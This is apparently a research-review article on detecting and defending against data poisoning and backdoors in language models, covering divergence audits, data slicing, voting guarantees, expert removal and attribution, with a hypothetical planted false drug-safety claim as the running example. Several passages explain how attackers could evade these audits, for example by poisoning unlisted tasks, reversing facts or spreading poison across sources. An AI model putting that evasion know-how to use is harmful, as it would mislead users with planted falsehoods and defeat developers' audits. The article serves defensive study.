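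Many of the missed poisons had little effect. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on the poisoned task, and the full audit identified 45 of those. This detection rate is high partly because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to set the alarm.

The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in that model's summaries of dialogues. In three runs on 48 other clean models, it flagged one, two and one of them. Searching only a short list of tasks is important for limiting false alarms. When the researchers searched for recurring phrases on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models.

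An attacker could avoid the audit by poisoning a task that is not on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. More varied harmless training data also made the poison harder to detect. The audit identified eight of 12 poisoned models when the training data included 20 harmless tasks, but at most two when it included 40 or 100. Using a list of ten tasks brought the number back to eight.

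A poison can also go undetected when it uses ordinary words. A model poisoned to write about birds did so in 92% of its verses, but the starting model also wrote about birds, so the phrase didn't count as new. An earlier attack went undetected because it rotated among five names for the same thing. A reversed fact would also be hard to catch by looking for new words. If the starting model writes that Veltramine "is not safe in pregnancy" and the fine-tuned one writes that it "is safe in pregnancy", the false version contains no new word.

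Access to the models' internals did not help much. Comparing next-token probabilities put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the Llama models, while comparing hidden states did so for 25 and comparing attention outputs for 29. The researchers could raise the count to all 108 by also comparing with clean fine-tuned models. But in three pairs of poisoned and clean models trained on the same task, the attention comparison ranked that task first in both, so it was detecting the fine-tuning rather than the poison. Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's trigger scanner on 18 of the poisoned models. It flagged none, which is unsurprising because these models have no trigger.

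### Why this comparison misses pretraining poison

If somebody plants the Veltramine claim in the pretraining data, the starting model already makes the claim and the fine-tuned model inherits it. Both models assign it similar probabilities, so the divergence is small. The search for new phrases then discards the claim because it appears in the starting model's answers. The comparison would therefore give no sign that either model is poisoned.

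The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining could be an exception. It barely worked in one base model until after fine-tuning. Comparing the base and fine-tuned versions would show a large difference, but only if the auditor's prompts happened to contain the trigger.

Another option is to make a reference model out of the suspect one. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) did this with image classifiers in *Pick your Poison*. They trained a copy of the suspect model to represent images as differently as possible from the original while staying accurate on a small set of trusted images, which tended to break a backdoor. They then searched for patterns that affected the original more than the repaired copy. Their methods countered every poisoning attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%, using trusted data equal to 1% of one training set and 2.5% of another. For a language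 model trained on a trillion tokens, 2.5% would be 25 billion tokens that someone would have to verify. It is also unclear whether comparing the original with a repaired copy would expose a false claim that the model repeats without a trigger.

### Dividing the data by source or at random

A developer with the pretraining data can divide it into slices, train a separate model on each, and compare the models. How the developer divides the data determines what the comparison can show.

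Suppose the attacker's 250 pages about Veltramine are all on health forums, and the developer splits the data by source into ten equal slices, one of which contains all the forums, and trains a model on each. The poison makes up 0.001% of the whole data set but 0.01% of the forum slice, so its effect should be stronger there. If the forum model outputs that the drug is safe in pregnancy and the models trained on medical papers and news output that it isn't, the developer knows to check the forum data.

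If the developer instead assigns documents to the ten slices at random, each slice gets about 25 of the poisoned pages, and the poisoning rate stays at 0.001%. If models learn a false claim according to its share of the text, all ten will learn it equally well. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, 25 may be too few for any of them to learn it, just as 100 were too few to install the gibberish backdoor. All ten models might then be clean, and the warning sign would be that they differ from the full model. Either way, the ten models would agree with each other, so comparing them wouldn't show the source of the poison.

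If a developer trains each model on a different source, the models will disagree about many things for innocent reasons, for example because novels contain little about blood-pressure tablets. To estimate how much of the disagreement is due to chance, the developer could split each source in half at random and train a model on each half. If both models trained on forums output the same claim and no others do, the claim probably came from the forums. But this can't show whether the claim is malicious, mistaken or correct. And if nearly everything written about a drug comes from one source, the other sources will contain too little about it for a useful comparison.

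The attacker may also spread the poison across sources, for example by posting comments on thousands of unrelated websites. If the developer sliced the data by website, those comments would be scattered across the slices. Slicing by date might work better against a sudden campaign. Nearly all of the Pravda network's English-language pages in Common Crawl appeared within a year, so a slice of recent pages would contain most of them.

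In every design, someone still has to ask about Veltramine or enter the secret trigger before the poison can make the models' outputs differ. A developer could automate part of this by running the models over a large body of text and ranking passages by Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Sun and colleagues did with tasks, but harmless differences between the data sources would probably rank highest.

### How many slices a guarantee needs

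The advantage of random slicing is that it can provide a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into *k* slices, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a slice using only the example's own content, so adding a poisoned example can't move other examples into different slices.

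Since each document goes into only one slice, *m* poisoned documents can affect at most *m* slices and so change at most *m* votes. Suppose the winning answer has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Ignoring ties, the winning answer is safe if

2*m* < *v*₁ − *v*₂

If all *k* models agree, *v*₁ = *k* and *v*₂ = 0, so *k* must be greater than 2*m*. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough, so a developer who wants to withstand that many needs more than 500 slices, each with about 0.2% of the data. If only 80% of the models choose the winning answer and the rest all choose the same alternative, the gap is 0.6*k* and the developer needs at least 834 slices. With a 60–40 split, the developer needs at least 2,501.

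The guarantee counts documents, however short they are. Withstanding the 2,000 articles in Alber and colleagues' lowest dose would take more than 4,000 slices.

Language models trained on such small slices would be poor. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models would give each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, each model would have about 26 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model (65 million) in Graf and colleagues' study of planted web comments. If the developer had 15 trillion tokens to divide, each model could have about 1.5 billion parameters, similar to Alber and colleagues' first models. The developer would mainly lose quality, since training the small models would take less computing power than training one large model on all the data.

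Levine and Feizi measured this loss on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing correct answers for half the test images.

| Data set | Slices | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes withstood |
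|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None |

Extra slices improved the guarantee on the digits, which are easy to learn, with little loss of accuracy. They weakened it on the photographs because the models became too inaccurate. Rare facts about drugs are probably more like the photographs, since the 0.2% of the data used to train one model may not mention Veltramine.

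A cleverer defence may be unable to avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting among slices is already within a constant factor of that limit.

In practice, voting may work much better than the guarantee suggests. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model. If 250 poisoned documents fell at random into 501 slices, about 197 slices would receive at least one. Most of those would receive only one, which would probably have no effect.

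### Voting on text

Voting is harder when models write text, because 500 models may produce 500 different sentences. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time or on short phrases. They also distinguish an attack that changes an answer in any way from one that produces a particular harmful answer.

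Suppose 501 models are asked whether Veltramine is safe in pregnancy. If 261 begin with "No" and 240 with "Avoid", an attacker who changed 11 votes could switch the first word from "No" to "Avoid", which does no harm. To make "Yes" win, the attacker would have to change about 168 votes, because "Yes" would need to overtake both of the other words. A guarantee against a specific harmful answer can therefore be much stronger than a guarantee that nothing will change.

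Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 slices of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The 500 models' vote selected the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the assistant call a wrong tool. Training took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the models ran one after another.

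They also tried real attacks on models trained from human preferences. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, an attack that promoted Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on a vote of 20 models. The guarantee couldn't have covered that much poison, which supports the idea that voting does better in practice than in the worst case.

However, all 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model. If that model had been poisoned during pretraining, the poison could have affected every vote. Using voting to protect against pretraining poison would require pretraining every model separately.

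### Cheaper ways to train on separate slices

A few small models might be enough for an auditor, who only needs to see which source makes a model repeat a false claim. This doesn't require a guarantee or a product that customers can use.

The most direct test is to leave out one source at a time and retrain, but with 20 sources this means training 20 models on 19 sources each. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024), Na, Magnusson and colleagues found an approximation that takes less compute. They pretrained one model on books and Wikipedia, then continued training separate copies on different slices of data, either scientific papers divided by field and year or Wikipedia articles divided by topic. To predict how a model trained on several slices would perform, they averaged the weights of the copies trained on those slices.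 A developer could train 20 copies, one per source, and simulate the removal of any source by leaving its copy out of the average.

In tests on models with 130 million and 1.1 billion parameters, the averaged models' perplexity correlated strongly with that of models trained on the combined data. But Na and colleagues wanted to choose good training data and did not look for poison. Their method identified the best combinations of data more reliably than the worst, whereas an auditor is looking for bad data. Perplexity is also a weak sign of poison, as the experiments with clean twins showed. Nobody has tested whether averaging would preserve a false claim that only one copy had learned.

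*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose parts a developer can switch off. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The team trained one expert on general web text and others separately on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Removing an expert removes the influence of its data without retraining. If the model's output described Veltramine as safe with the Reddit expert on and as harmful with it off, an auditor would have traced the poison to the Reddit data in minutes.

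This design avoids the loss of quality that would come with using 501 tiny models. Across 31 tasks, the combined model outperformed the general web model by 41% on average. But Shi and colleagues built it to respect data owners' wishes, not to find poison. Every expert started from the same model trained on Common Crawl text, so a poison in that text would stay in the model whichever specialist experts the auditor switched off.

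Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Halder and colleagues found that the relationship between the poisoning rate and the damage to perplexity changed with model size and during training. But in base models tested by Graf and colleagues, the effect of planted company preferences stayed roughly stable from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. After post-training, however, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15%. Testing a small base model might therefore reveal that the data contains a poison, but not whether the finished assistant will show its effect.

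Researchers could test a slice audit by planting a harmless poison in one source and checking whether auditors who didn't know about it could find the source. Godey and colleagues offer the Gaperon models as a test bed for detecting poison, but these models would be only partly suitable. Their poisoned samples were scattered throughout the pretraining data, so slicing by source would not concentrate them. With the saved models from Zhang and colleagues' study, researchers could compare a poisoned model with its clean twin, but could not compare models trained on different slices.

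### Comparing models from different developers

A customer can't retrain the models but can ask several companies' models the same question. This costs little and can expose a poison that reached only one company, for example through its private fine-tuning data. If one assistant calls Veltramine safe and five others don't, the customer has a reason to investigate.

Agreement is much less informative, because developers share so much of their data. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open pretraining collections. A poisoned page in Common Crawl can therefore reach models from many developers. If three developers' models each had an independent 10% chance of absorbing a poison, the chance that all three would absorb it would be 0.1%. If the developers used the same pages and similar filters,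 that chance could be close to 10%. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues point out in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) that poison can also spread when one model learns from another's answers.

An older model can be a better reference than a rival's new one if its training data predates the attack. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data predates most of the Pravda pages, would be useful for checking the Pravda network's later claims about older events. It couldn't help with a story about a 2025 event, because its training data doesn't cover that year. A disagreement between the older and newer models might also mean that the facts had changed or that the newer model had been trained on a correction.

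### Inspecting the suspicious data

Once a comparison points to a slice, the developer can examine its documents. But a twentieth of a trillion-token data set is 50 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, so nobody can read them all.

The usual quality filters are not designed to recognise poison. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with their planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. They did not consider the difference significant. A filter for imitation chats would catch documents like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but Graf and colleagues also planted claims without speaker labels.

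A developer could have a language model read the documents and flag suspicious ones. In a slice of 50 million documents, wrongly flagging just 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 500,000 false alarms. Knowing the topic makes this far more practical. If a search for "Veltramine" returned the attacker's 250 pages and 2,000 harmless ones, the same error rate would produce only 20 false alarms. The model should have access to trusted medical guidelines, since it may have learned the same false claim from the same web pages.

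Work on images gives some reason to be cautious about relying on human readers or trusted samples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that people missed many poisoned images, and did little better than chance when the attacker had altered the image slightly but left its label correct. Many automatic detectors need a set of clean examples for comparison, and a little poison in that set can make them much less effective. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when given 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A slice audit could have a similar weakness if the supposedly clean slice contained some of the attacker's pages.

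Zeng and colleagues' own method searches for the split of the data that makes a model trained on one part perform worst on the other. It relies on the idea that poisoned data follows different patterns from clean data. Under a wide range of attacks, it selected sets of images with no poison in them. It may not work as well on text, because a fluent page that calls a drug safe can be as predictable as one that calls it dangerous.

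Developers can also compare a source with an earlier version of itself. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that, if a source was once clean, a fast statistical test can detect effective poisoning more reliably than guessing. On two image data sets, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing detectors. Web text is harder to test because it changes constantly for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the developer must be sure that the earlier version was clean.

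The developer can also search the training data for the wording of a false answer. This works if the model is repeating a sentence from the data, but a model can learn to produce text that appears nowhere in it. Bouaziz and colleagues designed text that taught models the secret responses without containing them, so a search for a response would have found nothing.

Data attribution avoids this problem by estimating how much each document influenced an answer, regardless of the document's wording. Retraining without a slice is a coarse form of attribution, and the developer can do the same with a smaller group of documents. If a small model trained on the forum slice answers that Veltramine is safe, the developer can remove the 250 suspicious pages and train it again. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a change in the answer came from removing the pages or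 from chance.
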